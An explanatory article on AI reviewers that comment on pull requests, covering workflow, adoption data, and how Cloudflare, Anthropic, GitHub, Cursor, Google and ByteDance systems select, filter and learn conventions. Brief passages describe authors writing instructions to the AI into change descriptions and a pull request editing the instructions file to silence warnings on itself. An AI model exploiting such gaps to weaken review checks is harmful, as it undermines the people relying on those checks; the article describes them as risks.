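# AI reviewers that comment unasked on code changes: trust and accountability

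## What is code review, and what changes when an AI comments unasked?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the team's shared code. Commercial teams and open-source projects mostly do this on a hosting platform such as GitHub or GitLab, where one page shows the change, the comments on it and the decision to accept it. The reviewers used to be colleagues, but many teams now also run an AI reviewer, a system built on a large language model that often comments without a request from anyone working on the change.

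### A small change, from opening to merge

Suppose an online shop shows its prices without tax, and a developer rewrites eight lines in two files so that the product page adds the tax. She makes the change on a branch, which is a separate copy of the code. She then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge her branch into the shared codebase (GitLab calls this a "merge request"). The person who proposes the change is called the author. The platform presents her proposal as a diff, which shows the old lines alongside the new ones and hides most of the code she didn't change. This saves reading time, but eight lines that look correct can break code in a third file, which the diff may not show.

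Opening the pull request starts automated checks, which run the project's tests, search for passwords left in the code by accident, scan the outside libraries and enforce style rules. Each check passes or fails. GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* recommends that they finish before any developer starts reading. Meanwhile, the author picks a colleague as reviewer. He reads the diff and leaves an inline comment, a remark attached to specific changed lines, asking what happens to products that are exempt from tax. She replies under it, corrects the code and pushes the new version to the same pull request. He is satisfied and approves the change.

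His approval matters because of branch protection. The shop's administrators have set the platform to block any merge into the main branch until the change has one approval and has passed every check. They can also have the platform cancel an approval when the author pushes further edits, so that nobody merges a version that wasn't approved. Her change has met both requirements, so she merges it. Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey of 327 studies from 2013 to 2025, describe the general workflow in much the same six steps: create the change, assign reviewers, comment, revise, approve, merge.

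### What review is for

Catching mistakes is the obvious purpose, and it is the one people name first. Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, put the question to staff at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 people doing reviews across 16 product teams, surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers and testers, and sorted 570 review comments by hand. Finding defects was the first motivation for 44% of the programmers. Another 39% put first what the study calls code improvement, meaning readability, consistent style and the removal of dead code, none of which bears on whether the program works. (The first-place counts add up to more than 873, so some respondents seem to have ranked two reasons equal.)

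The remaining purposes concern the team more than the code. Review passes knowledge between author and reviewer. It keeps everyone aware of how the code is changing, so that nobody can alter it in secret, and it ensures that more than one person understands each part of the codebase ("shared ownership" in the study). Only 6% to 9% of the programmers ranked any one of these purposes first. Yet all but one of the interviewees mentioned learning unprompted, and one senior developer thought a review was not as good as it could have been if the reader learned nothing about that area of the code.

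Reviewers' comments were less about finding defects than either group expected. Of the 570 comments, 29% were about code improvement and 14% about defects, and 65 of the 78 defect comments concerned small logic errors such as a wrong condition. The second most frequent category was understanding, which covered questions about why the author had made the change and the answers to them. Bacchelli and Bird think defect comments are scarce because reviewers often don't understand the change well enough. Survey respondents said that finding defects takes more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and 91% said that unfamiliar files take them longer to review.

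These figures come from one company in 2012. The researchers sampled only threads with at least two comments, which leaves out every remark that nobody answered and probably inflates the share of questions. Defect comments can also matter more than their low share suggests, since one that stops a wrong charge to customers may be worth fifty about variable names. The study is still a useful baseline for what human reviewers do, and later researchers have applied its categories to AI reviewers.

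In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted inline comments from open-source projects by purpose, counting only the comment that opened each conversation. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments fell under code improvement or defect detection. When people reviewed code that other people had written, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, and a further 4% to 6% passed on knowledge, for instance by pointing the author to an existing file to copy from. A language model did the sorting, but its labels agreed closely with a researcher's on a sample of 383 comments. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer opened ended with its first comment, while about half of those between people went on for several rounds. The design of Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, encourages these one-comment conversations because,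 according to GitHub's documentation, Copilot cannot see replies to its comments, though people can.

So an AI reviewer addresses the two purposes that programmers rank highest and does little for the others. The author may well learn something from its comments. But when a model reads the tax code, the shop does not gain a second person who understands it, and may lose one if the colleague reads less carefully as a result.

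### Who starts the review, and what the review can do

In the invented case, the author chose her reviewer, and she can choose an AI reviewer the same way. With Copilot, she clicks "Request" beside its name on the pull request. This is on-demand review, which is Copilot's default.

An administrator turns on unprompted review by adding a rule to the repository, the store that holds a project's code. Every new pull request to the chosen branches then gets a review. GitHub's instructions show how to apply the rule to all of an organisation's repositories whose names fit a pattern. One option repeats the review each time the author pushes new edits, and another starts it while the pull request is still a draft, before the author has declared it ready for anyone to read. When automatic review became an independent repository rule in September 2025, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) suggested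 that teams might begin with a single review when a pull request opens and add reviews of later pushes only for critical branches.

"Unasked" here means that the people working on the change did not request the review. Somebody enabled the tool, perhaps a team lead or an administrator whom the author has never met. A borderline case is that some individual subscribers can turn on automatic review for all their own pull requests, so they did ask, but only once and in general. Someone may also enable automatic review without knowing it. GitHub released a product called Code Quality on 20 July 2026, and enabling it on a repository also created a rule that requested a Copilot review of every pull request, every later push and every draft. Users told the company that adding a reviewer should be their own choice, and within three weeks GitHub (2026) had switched those settings off again. Later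 that August, GitHub extended automatic review to pull requests that bots open, which may have no human author, provided an organisation's policy allows it.

A reviewer on GitHub can comment, request changes or approve. By default Copilot only comments, so its review does not count towards the approvals a repository requires, and a team can ignore it and merge. Since 1 September 2026 each Copilot review has also included an assessment of whether the pull request is ready to approve, but this does not by itself affect whether the change can be merged. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a preview, opened the same day, in which administrators can let Copilot's approval count towards the required ones, for the whole repository or for chosen file paths. This option is off by default.

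An AI reviewer can block a merge indirectly if branch protection requires its approval, because the merge then waits until the AI approves. The AI company Anthropic offers this arrangement with Claude Approvals, which has been in beta since November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026). An AI reviewer's role can therefore range from commenting on request, through commenting automatically, to blocking and approving automatically. A wrong comment wastes the time someone spends reading and dismissing it, and a wrong block delays good code, but a wrong approval can put a defect into the shared codebase without any person having read the change.

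### From rule checkers to agents

In 1976 Michael Fagan, an engineer at IBM, set out a formal review procedure he called inspection, in which a group read code line by line in long meetings. Inspection found defects, but it was slow. One later study that Bacchelli and Bird cite put the time lost to scheduling at 20% of the total elapsed time. Review software replaced the meetings by letting reviewers write comments at different times and from different places, which led to the lighter practice of reviewing pull requests.

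Static analysis brought automated comments to code review well before language models did. A static analysis tool examines code without running it and reports each place that matches a predefined rule, such as an unused variable. A bot, which is an account run by a program, can then post these reports as comments on the pull request. Such tools are narrow but predictable. The same code produces the same warning, and an author who doubts the warning can look up the rule. Yang and colleagues describe most of the research on improving review similarly, as rule-based or dependent on simple learned models, with each technique confined to one isolated task, such as recommending a reviewer or predicting which changes contain defects.

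A language-model reviewer can comment in ordinary prose on anything in the diff, including problems for which nobody has written a rule. GitHub launched Copilot's review feature in April 2025 and has since rebuilt it as an agent, a system that plans its own steps and can fetch other files from the repository before it comments. It can also use outside tools that a team has connected, for example to look up the bug report that a pull request mentions.

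Fetching context lets an AI reviewer see code that the diff hides. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes an example from GitHub in which one AI reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. A file outside the proposed change showed that the app already handled missing products, so Copilot had grounds to drop the warning. This check is part of the newest arrangement, from December 2026, in which several AI reviewers, up to eight in the most thorough setting, read the same change independently and Copilot merges their findings into one review.

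GitHub uses several runs of the same model because separate runs can spot different bugs. If a language-model reviewer posts nothing, the code may be sound, or another run might have found a fault, whereas an author who gets no comments from a static analysis tool at least knows that none of its rules matched. The language model's comments look much like a colleague's. They appear in the same place beside the code, and an author can resolve them or apply the suggested edit with a few clicks.

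### How common it has become

Zhong and colleagues collected 278,790 inline review conversations from 300 open-source projects on GitHub, from 2022 to November 2025, and sorted them by whether a person or an AI agent had posted the first comment. Agents had opened 155,397 of them, or 55.7%. Nearly all of the agents' conversations were about code submitted by people. Only 928 were about code submitted by an agent, and in 872 of those the agent was reviewing its own work.

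This figure describes projects that had already taken up AI review in earnest, not software at large. To enter the sample, a project needed at least 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity), at least one closed pull request every month, and at least 100 pull requests that AI agents had reviewed. The last condition made a high share almost certain. The figure also counts individual comments, so a tool that leaves five on a change where a colleague would leave one counts five times, whether or not anyone acts on them. Code authors adopted a much smaller share of the agents' suggested edits than of the human reviewers'.

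Other features of the method lower the figure. The researchers counted a tool as an agent only from the date its maker announced agent abilities, which was 19 May 2025 for Copilot. Since the data begin in 2022, the agents' share in the final months was probably higher than the overall figure. The study also counts text that a person generated with AI and posted under their own name as human. It cannot separate unprompted reviews from requested ones, because it identifies which account commented but not what triggered the comment.

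In March 2026, GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* reported that Copilot accounted for more than one in five of all code reviews on GitHub and that its use had grown tenfold since launch. This is the vendor's own count, covers only one product, and also mixes automatic and requested reviews. Still, it is a better guide than 55.7% to what a developer on an arbitrary GitHub project might meet, and it is a large share for a feature that was then less than a year old.

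Suppose the shop is among them. Its administrators switched on automatic review last spring, and by the time the colleague opens the tax change, an AI reviewer has left three comments beside the diff. Does he still read the lines without comments, and after a month of trivial comments, does he read the comments at all? Does he believe a confident comment that may be mistaken, and what does he assume about the lines the AI reviewer didn't comment on? If the shop charges the wrong tax for a week, somebody has to answer for it, and that could be the author, the colleague who approved the change, the administrator who enabled the tool or the company that sold it.

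## How does an AI reviewer find and choose its comments?

One of the three comments on the shop's tax change is a warning that the product page will crash if a product has no tax category. The new code finds a product's tax category and reads the rate from it, so a product without a category would give the customer an error page. The suggested fix is a null check, a line that tests for a missing value (called "null" in many programming languages) before the program continues.

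Whether the warning is right depends on code that the diff doesn't show. If every product comes through a catalogue file that fills in a standard category, the null check is pointless. But if gift cards reach the same page by an older route that skips the catalogue file, every gift card page will crash. The warning starts as a candidate finding, a possible comment that the system may still discard. The system should post this one if the shop sells gift cards and discard it otherwise.

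### From the trigger to the surrounding code

Cloudflare, which sells network and security services for websites, built an AI reviewer for its own engineers and describes it in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026). The review starts when someone opens a merge request on GitLab. The system chooses how many agents to run based on the size of the change and the files it touches. A change of up to ten lines gets a coordinator and one general reviewer, and a change of up to 100 lines gets four agents. Longer changes get the full set, as do those that touch more than 20 files or any file whose path suggests it is related to security. The tax change rewrites eight lines, which the system counts as sixteen because it adds removed lines to new ones, so it would get four agents.

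A filter removes files that would only add noise, such as lists of library versions and code that another program generated. Cloudflare exempts database migrations, the scripts that change how a database stores its data, because tools often label them as generated although they need review. The filter can also hide a defect. If the shop's tax file were mislabeled as generated, no agent would see the new lookup in the diff.

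Each agent reads the parts of the diff that concern its job, and it can open other files or search the codebase. An agent that sees only the diff can't tell whether the shop needs the null check. One that opens the catalogue file will find the standard category and may stop there, which is a mistake only if the shop sells gift cards. To be right in both kinds of shop, it has to search for every route to the product page. That search fails if the gift card code is in a repository the agent can't read, and Cloudflare concedes that its reviewers can't verify whether every program that depends on a changed interface has been updated.

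Some evidence suggests that the extra reading is worthwhile. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that OpenAI trained for Codex, its coding product. Given only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many serious problems in open-source code but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. GitHub reports that positive feedback on Copilot's comments rose by 8.1% after a similar redesign. The redesign also lets Copilot read linked issues, so it can detect when code that looks sound doesn't do what the project asked for.

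Reading more text also brings the risk that an author will write instructions to the AI into it. Cloudflare's coordinator receives the author's description of the change, so the system strips out the markers that would let such instructions pass for part of the prompt.

### One broad prompt or several specialists

In Cloudflare's first, much simpler attempt, engineers gave a model the diff and a rough prompt and asked it to find bugs. The model returned vague suggestions, syntax errors that didn't exist, and advice to consider adding error handling to functions that already had it. The post doesn't analyse the causes, but two seem likely. The diff can leave out existing error handling, and a bare request for bugs sets no threshold for what counts as one, so the model can nearly always find something to report.

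The replacement runs up to seven specialist reviewers, which cover security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, Cloudflare's internal engineering rules, and the file that tells AI agents about the project. Each reviewer's prompt lists what to report and what to ignore. The security prompt limits findings to problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous" and excludes theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the prompts, because without them developers get a stream of speculative warnings and learn to ignore it. An exclusion can also remove a true finding. For example, a reviewer may leave out a bug that affects only products without a tax category because that condition seems unlikely, even though gift cards meet it.

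Cloudflare changed the instructions, the access to code and the filtering when it divided the work, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the division. Li, Dam and Ahmed (2026), in *When Single Agent Is Enough*, tested the division more directly. They compared a research system of 18 agents, each responsible for one aspect of code quality, with a single agent whose prompt merged all 18 sets of instructions. They also built two systems of their own, one with a single agent that had all the analysis tools and one with several agents that had one tool each. The single agents did about as well as the teams, and sometimes better, at lower cost. The study used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and relied heavily on language models to grade the output, so its results may not hold for Cloudflare's stronger models. But its merged prompt was long and specific, unlike Cloudflare's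 first attempt, which suggests that precise instructions may explain much of Cloudflare's improvement.

*The More the Better?* (2026), a comparison on a financial review task, points out that teams of agents also tend to differ from single agents in ways other than the division of work, such as an added filter or a different model for one member. In *Building a better Bugbot*, Kaplan (2026) reports that Bugbot, the reviewer from the AI code editor company Cursor, improved most when the company replaced a fixed sequence of parallel runs with an agent that decides where to look. The new agent was too cautious at first. After months of holding earlier versions back, Cursor had to rewrite the prompts to make this one pursue every suspicious pattern.

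### Checking and merging the candidates

At Cloudflare, the specialists send their findings to the coordinator, which runs on the most capable models because it has the hardest job. It merges duplicates, moves findings to the right category, and drops those that look speculative, trivial, false or contrary to the project's conventions. When a finding is in doubt, the coordinator reads the source code.

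The null check could go wrong at each of these steps. Both files in the tax change might read the category without testing for null. If the coordinator merges the two warnings into one, the developer may fix only the line that the merged warning mentions. The coordinator may also drop the warning as mistaken if the shop's written conventions say that every product has a category, a rule written before the shop sold gift cards. Or it may keep a false warning because it opened the product page but not the catalogue file.

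Anthropic launched its own product, Code Review, in March 2026. According to Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026), several agents look for bugs in parallel, and the system then verifies the candidates to remove false positives, which are reports of problems that don't exist. Anthropic's documentation, *Code Review*, adds that each agent looks for a different class of problem and that the verification step checks candidates against how the code actually behaves. Teams can require stricter evidence, such as a file and line citation for any claim about behaviour, instead of an inference from a name. If the shop had a function called "load product with defaults", an agent that trusted the name would dismiss the warning, while one that had to cite the line might discover that the function does nothing for gift cards. Anthropic says its engineers mark under 1% of the findings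 as incorrect.

Bugbot's earlier design ran eight passes over the same change, shuffling the order of the diff each time, and used a vote to discard any bug that only one pass had found. A separate model then checked the rest. If only one pass checked the gift card case, the vote would discard the real defect. The vote also gives less protection against false alarms than it seems to, because eight runs of one model can make the same wrong assumption about the catalogue.

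No later step can recover a defect that the agents never raised. *Issue-Oriented Agent-Based Framework for Automated Review Comment Generation* (2025) presents a research system with five specialists and a critic, and acknowledges that the critic's judgement depends on the quality and variety of the candidate comments. The critic picks only one comment, so a correct null warning would also be lost if the critic chose another.

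### Deciding what is worth a person's time

A finding can be true and still not deserve a comment. Trębacz and colleagues put the aim of OpenAI's reviewer as a sum, in which the expected benefit of a comment has to exceed what it costs people:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose the null warning has a 60% chance of being correct, the shop would lose 300 minutes of work to the crash, checking the claim takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 15. Posting the warning then saves an average of 180 − 5 − 6 = 169 minutes. A comment about a misspelled word might be 95% certain and save one minute. If checking it takes two minutes and a false alarm wastes the same 15, posting it loses an average of 1.8 minutes, so it is an unwanted comment, true but not worth acting on.

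With these numbers, the null warning would be worth posting even at a 10% chance of being correct, and a reviewer that followed this calculation would post many false alarms about serious bugs. Trębacz and colleagues instead accepted somewhat lower recall (the share of real defects that the reviewer reports) for higher precision (the share of its comments that are correct), because people bypass a noisy tool. A false alarm does more harm than the 15 minutes lost if it also makes the colleague less willing to read the next comment.

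Severity labels make some of these decisions visible. Cloudflare's specialists mark a finding as critical if it will cause an outage or an attacker could exploit it, as a warning if it is a measurable regression or a concrete risk, and otherwise as a suggestion. Anthropic's Code Review uses "Important" for a bug to fix before merging, "Nit" for a minor issue, and "Pre-existing" for a bug that was already there. When it reviewed a change to TrueNAS's open-source storage software, it found that an old bug in adjacent code was silently erasing stored encryption keys. Cloudflare tells its security reviewer to ignore problems in unchanged code that the merge request doesn't affect. A change's author then doesn't get comments about other people's mistakes, but a bug like the one in TrueNAS could remain.

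A label can also hide a finding. Anthropic's documentation suggests that teams cap nits at five per review and only count the rest, because reviewers can always find more to polish in prose and configuration files. If the system mistook the null check for a style issue and ranked it sixth among the nits, the colleague would see it only as part of "plus 3 similar items". By default, Anthropic's reviewer also doesn't comment on formatting or missing tests.

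Where the comments appear also matters. Cloudflare posts one structured comment per review along with threads on particular lines, and Anthropic combines an overview with inline comments. A summary can put the crash above the minor points, and the colleague reads it once. An inline comment lets him compare the claim with the code beside it, but each one interrupts his reading. To limit these interruptions, Copilot groups repeated instances of the same problem into one comment.

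GitHub reports that Copilot averages about 5.1 comments per review and posts none in 29% of reviews. GitHub would rather it post nothing than post unhelpful comments. When Anthropic's reviewer finds nothing, it marks its check on the pull request as having found no issues and sometimes adds a short confirmation. A review without comments takes none of the colleague's time, but he can't tell from it whether the agents missed the gift card problem or one found it and the coordinator dropped it.

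### How the comments read

Zhong and colleagues also used a language model to classify how the comments in their open-source sample were written. When AI agents reviewed code by people, 87.7% of their comments pointed out a weakness and proposed a fix without asking a question, compared with 31.3% of human reviewers' comments on such code. About 43% of the human comments contained a question, compared with 4% of the agents'. Cursor's reviewer was an exception among the agents, since 86.4% of its comments pointed out a weakness without proposing a fix.

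In the shop, an AI reviewer would typically comment that the tax category may be null and supply the line to insert. A colleague might instead ask, "Can a gift card get here?" The author would have to find out, and would then know whether the problem exists. She can act on the AI comment more quickly, but she can also accept the line without answering that question. If the shop had no gift cards, the added check would be pointless, and later readers would wonder what it is for.

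The agents' comments were also harder to read. They averaged 43 to 44 on a 0-to-100 scale where higher scores mean easier text, while human reviewers' comments averaged 67 to 73. The score depends on sentence and word length, so long technical names lower it even where a programmer would find them clear. The gap is large, but the score doesn't measure whether developers misunderstood the comments.

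### After the next commit

When the author pushes a new version, Cloudflare's coordinator receives its previous review and the state of each thread. The coordinator must repeat any finding that remains, and the system closes the threads for findings it judges fixed. A thread that a person closed stays closed unless the problem has become materially worse. If the developer replies "won't fix", the coordinator treats the finding as resolved. If the developer replies "I disagree", it reads the reasons and either accepts them or argues back. Anthropic's reviewer doesn't respond to replies, but it closes threads for fixed issues if the team has set it to run after every push. Its documentation suggests suppressing new nits after the first review, so that a one-line fix doesn't go through seven rounds of comments on style.

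Automatic closing depends on the system being able to recognise a repair. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the thread, and establishing that the problem is fixed. Suppose the developer adds the null check and makes the page skip the tax when there is no category. Gift card pages no longer crash, and the coordinator detects the check and closes the thread. But if the shop should charge tax on some gift cards, the page now shows a wrong price instead of an error, and the closed thread makes the problem look fixed.

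### Costs, overrides and failures

From 10 March to 9 April 2026, Cloudflare's system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests in 5,169 repositories. Half the reviews finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The system produced 159,103 findings, about 1.2 per review, a rate Cloudflare kept low on purpose. The total probably counts some findings more than once, because the system repeats any finding the author hasn't fixed. In Cloudflare's table, almost 9% of the code quality reviewer's findings are critical (6,460 of 74,898), although Cloudflare says the security reviewer has the highest share, at 4%. The null warning would most likely come from the code quality reviewer, which produced nearly half of all findings.

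A review cost Cloudflare $1.19 on average, from 20 cents for the smallest changes to $1.68 for those that got all the specialists. At launch, Anthropic said its reviews cost $15 to $25 and took about 20 minutes on average. The figures aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic's is what customers pay, while Cloudflare counts one of its models as free since it runs on the company's own platform. Still, price affects how often a team can afford a review. Cloudflare reviews each merge request 2.7 times on average, and at that rate Anthropic's service would cost about $40 to $68 per change.

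Cloudflare's system can approve or block a merge request. A human reviewer who needs to ship an urgent fix can comment "break glass", which forces an approval whatever the AI found. Engineers did this 288 times in the month, on 0.6% of merge requests. Cloudflare is proud of the low number, but it is hard to interpret without the number of blocks, and the rules favour approval anyway.

The system also handles its own failures. It stops any specialist that produces no output for 60 seconds. Otherwise, each specialist has five minutes, or ten for code quality, within an overall limit of 25 minutes. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one from the same family and tries the original again after two minutes. Engineers used to cancel reviews that looked stuck while a model was still working, but a message every 30 seconds almost entirely stopped this. The time limits keep one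 slow specialist from delaying the rest, but if the code quality reviewer ran out of time on the tax change, the coordinator might never receive the null warning.

Anthropic's reviewer doesn't automatically retry a failed run. The check's title reports the error or timeout, but the check ends with the same neutral status as a completed review and doesn't block the merge. A developer who looks only at the status could mistake a failed review for one that found nothing.

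## How does an AI reviewer adapt to a team's conventions?

A separate service supplies the panel of recommended products on the shop's product page. When that service fails, the page's code receives an exception (an error signal) and ignores it, which programmers call swallowing the exception. An AI reviewer may well warn about this, because a swallowed exception can hide a fault for months. The developers ignore the exception on purpose because an empty panel is better than an error page, so they dismiss the warning every time.

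In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), Lin, Liang and colleagues studied how developers replied to CodeRabbit, a widely used AI reviewer. When developers rejected a comment, 42% of the time it was valid but didn't fit how they worked. One developer, for example, turned down a suggestion to add error handling because the project was still a prototype. This share grew by about 0.3 percentage points a month over two years, while the share of comments that were invalid fell. As the models improve, poor fit with a team's conventions may account for more of the remaining rejections.

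An AI reviewer can learn a team's conventions from a file of instructions, from existing code and earlier reviews, from preferences it stores when developers reply or react to its comments, or from a record of which comments developers accepted. These methods differ in whether anyone can read what the reviewer has learned and how hard it is to correct.

### Instructions that the team writes

The most direct way for a team to teach an AI reviewer its conventions is to write them in a text file in the repository. For Copilot, a file named copilot-instructions.md covers the whole repository, and other files can cover only the paths they list. GitHub's *Unlocking the full power of Copilot code review* recommends short, direct rules with code examples, and warns that files of more than about 1,000 lines can make Copilot's behaviour inconsistent. An online shop could state its rule on ignoring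 exceptions in two sentences: "Optional parts of a page, such as recommendations, may ignore exceptions. Code that handles prices, tax or payment must not."

Anyone with access to the repository can read this file, and the platform keeps a history of who changed each line. The team can undo a bad instruction by reverting the edit that introduced it. An edit normally goes through a pull request, so a colleague can object before it reaches the main branch.

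This protection has a gap, however, because a pull request can change the rules that Copilot applies to it. GitHub has Copilot read the instructions from the branch under review so that a team can test new ones before merging them. If an author adds "ignore swallowed exceptions" to the instructions file, warnings about them may disappear from that review, and a human reviewer has to spot the extra line. The gap would matter more if the file also controlled what the AI may approve.

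Tools also differ in which files they read. CodeRabbit automatically detects instruction files written for other AI tools, including Copilot's. Cursor's reviewer, Bugbot, reads files named BUGBOT.md but not the rules that guide Cursor's coding assistant, according to *Does Bugbot respect .cursor/rules or only BUGBOT.md?*, a thread on the company's forum. If the shop wrote its convention only in the assistant's rules, the assistant would write code that swallows exceptions and Bugbot would keep flagging it. The forum's advice is to put the convention in one shared document and link to it from BUGBOT.md.

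Instructions go out of date when the code changes and nobody edits the instruction file. Cloudflare checks whether each repository's instructions for AI agents are up to date. But such a check can't supply conventions that developers follow and have never written down.

### Existing code and earlier reviews

Retrieval, the search for related material outside the diff, can also help an AI reviewer follow unwritten conventions. CodeRabbit uses issues, past pull requests, and code in linked repositories. If the shop's other pages also ignore failures in optional services, those examples may lead the model to drop its warning.

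When the reviewer learns from the code and the review history, nobody has to maintain a separate list of rules, and everyone with access can read what it learns from. It may still be hard to find out which examples influenced a particular comment. If the model draws the wrong lesson, there is no single entry to delete, so the team has to fix the old code or write an instruction that overrides the lesson.

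An AI reviewer can easily mistake a team's bad habits for its conventions, because a search of the code finds what the team has done, which may not be what it would recommend. For example, if twenty old pages in an online shop swallow payment errors because nobody has had time to fix them, the model can treat those pages as precedents.

Retrieval can also miss relevant information. In a case Lin and colleagues describe, CodeRabbit advised a developer to open an issue about an outdated library. The developer replied that an issue already existed and that they had previously asked CodeRabbit for one.

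### Preferences stored from replies and reactions

CodeRabbit also keeps short statements of preference, which it calls learnings. In an example it gives, which is close to the shop's, the AI reviewer suggests nested blocks for catching exceptions in a login component. A developer replies that nesting makes faults harder to trace, and that the team prefers to stop early and return a specific error code. CodeRabbit replies that it will remember this, then stores a one-sentence instruction to prefer early returns in authentication code, together with the pull request number, the file name and the developer's account.

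Administrators can edit or delete learnings on a dashboard, and any user can ask for a change by writing a comment to CodeRabbit. By default, a learning from a conversation needs no approval. Administrators can set a delay of up to 30 days to give themselves time to reject it, but if nobody looks at it, it takes effect when the delay ends. Learnings that CodeRabbit infers by itself during a review skip this delay. On the hosted service, a new learning applies only to the pull request it came from until that pull request merges, which keeps out learnings from abandoned work. But whoever approves the pull request is approving its code, and may never have seen the learning.

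A learning can also affect reviews it wasn't meant for. When CodeRabbit reviews a private repository, it uses all of the organisation's learnings by default, so a remark about the recommendations panel could affect reviews of the payment system. CodeRabbit acknowledges that learnings about exceptions in one programming language might wrongly influence reviews of code in another, and it lets teams limit learnings to one repository. It also advises teams to check their learnings every quarter and delete any that contradict current practice, because conflicting learnings can make reviews inconsistent.

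Copilot Memory, which is still in public preview, ties what it stores more closely to the code by recording "facts" about a repository with citations of the code that supports them. Copilot creates these facts only in response to actions by people who can change the repository, and it checks the citations against the current branch before using a fact. Copilot doesn't apply individual users' stored preferences in code review.

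The citation check should catch many stored facts that have gone out of date, but it is less likely to catch one that was never true. Copilot might wrongly record that every product has a tax category, citing the catalogue file, which fills in a standard category. Gift cards skip that file, but the citation would still be valid. Copilot's coding agent can use the same stored facts, so it might write the tax lookup without a null check, and the reviewer would have no reason to ask for one.

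A repository's owners can delete a mistaken fact. Asking the agent to forget it only downvotes it, according to the documentation for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Administrators can also turn the memory off for a repository, as GitHub's *Copilot Memory has more controls for deletion, scope, and the Copilot CLI* (2026) announced. Copilot then stops storing and reading facts there but keeps the existing ones, so a mistaken fact could return if someone soon turned the memory back on.

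Cursor's Bugbot can learn a team's conventions without anyone explaining them. Cursor lists three important signals: reactions to Bugbot's comments, replies to them, and problems that human reviewers point out. According to *Bugbot Learned Rules and MCP Support*, Bugbot automatically turns these signals into candidate rules, promotes the ones that gather more support, and disables the ones that stop being useful. Cursor has counted more than 44,000 learned rules across more than 110,000 repositories with learning switched on, so most of those repositories probably had none.

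Teams can manage the rules on a dashboard, but the rules can be hard to find. After a redesign, the user Yann_Baelli asked in *BugBot's Learned Rules disapeared?* whether they had been removed, and learned from a reply that they had moved to another page. Reactions are harder to interpret than replies. A developer at the shop who downvotes the warning about swallowed exceptions might mean that it doesn't apply to this panel, that there is no time to deal with it today, or that the team never wants to see it again.

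### Training on what people accept

In the fourth route, a company uses past decisions to train the model that writes the comments, or to filter its output. Google's AutoCommenter, described in *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024), is an early example. Google trained a language model on about 800,000 examples taken from human review comments that linked to a page of coding guidance. Given a file, the model returned a location in the code and the guideline that the code there appeared to break.

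Such a model stores what it has learned about conventions across its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which nobody can read as a list of rules. This caused trouble when Google's advice on Python imports changed in early 2022. Many of the training comments predated the change, so AutoCommenter kept enforcing the old advice. Within days of its release to about 3,000 volunteers, many had complained. Retraining would have been slow and expensive, so the engineers wrote filters by hand to suppress the outdated comments.

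Some of AutoCommenter's comments were correct but unwelcome. Its useful ratio, the share of rated comments that developers rated positively, had stalled at about 54%. Fifteen developers re-rated about 370 of these rated comments without seeing the original ratings and found clear patterns among those that weren't useful, such as requests to add a missing full stop to a code comment. Suppressing 17 guidelines would have raised the ratio on past feedback to 66%. With five more suppressed and clearer summaries for the common ones, AutoCommenter reached its target of 80%.

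Developers rated only about 10% of the comments during review, so the ratio reflects a vocal minority. The researchers also compared the code before and after the comments and estimated that developers resolved about 40% of them. When Google gave AutoCommenter to about half its developers in July 2023, it found no significant change in review time or the number of review rounds, though coding became slightly faster.

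ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, made this kind of pruning routine. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer with more than 12,000 weekly users. One model checks code against 219 rules, and a second filters the findings. Its precision peaked at 75%. Measuring precision takes human labour, so ByteDance also tracks the "Outdated Rate", the share of comments seen by developers where the flagged lines later changed. For code in Go, one of the company's main programming languages, this rate reached 26.7%, compared with 35% to 46% for comments by human reviewers. In the first ten weeks, precision improved but the Outdated Rate stayed at around 15%.

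ByteDance considers retiring a rule when its comments are accurate but developers consistently leave the code unchanged. Removing underperforming rules helped raise the Outdated Rate, but part of that gain comes from dropping ignored comments, which raises the average even if the remaining comments are no better than before.

The same policy could also remove rules that matter. Developers changed the flagged lines after 31.5% of the comments about spelling but only 11.5% of those about SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. This doesn't prove that they ignored real flaws, since SQL injection accounted for only 0.08% of all comments and many of those may have been false alarms. But even if the comments were accurate, that wouldn't protect the rule from removal, because ByteDance looks for high precision combined with a low Outdated Rate when it retires rules.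 The decision is at least visible, because staff can block a category of rules without retraining the model.

### Predicting a rejection

Lin and colleagues trained small language models to predict whether a developer would reject a CodeRabbit comment, so that a system could drop it before anyone saw it. They used 30,776 comments whose replies GPT-5.1 had sorted into acceptances, discussions and rejections, and tested the models on 297 that people had labelled. The best model read both the comment and the diff. Its precision was 68%, which here means that developers had rejected 68% of the comments it predicted they would reject. Its recall was 87%, so it caught 87% of the rejected comments. F1 combines the two in an average that stays low if either one is low:

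F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.68 × 0.87 ÷ (0.68 + 0.87) ≈ 0.76

An F1 of 76% may be only four points higher than the score of a filter that drops every comment. Developers rejected 56% of the comments in the full dataset. If the test sample was similar, that filter would have a precision of 56% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 72%.

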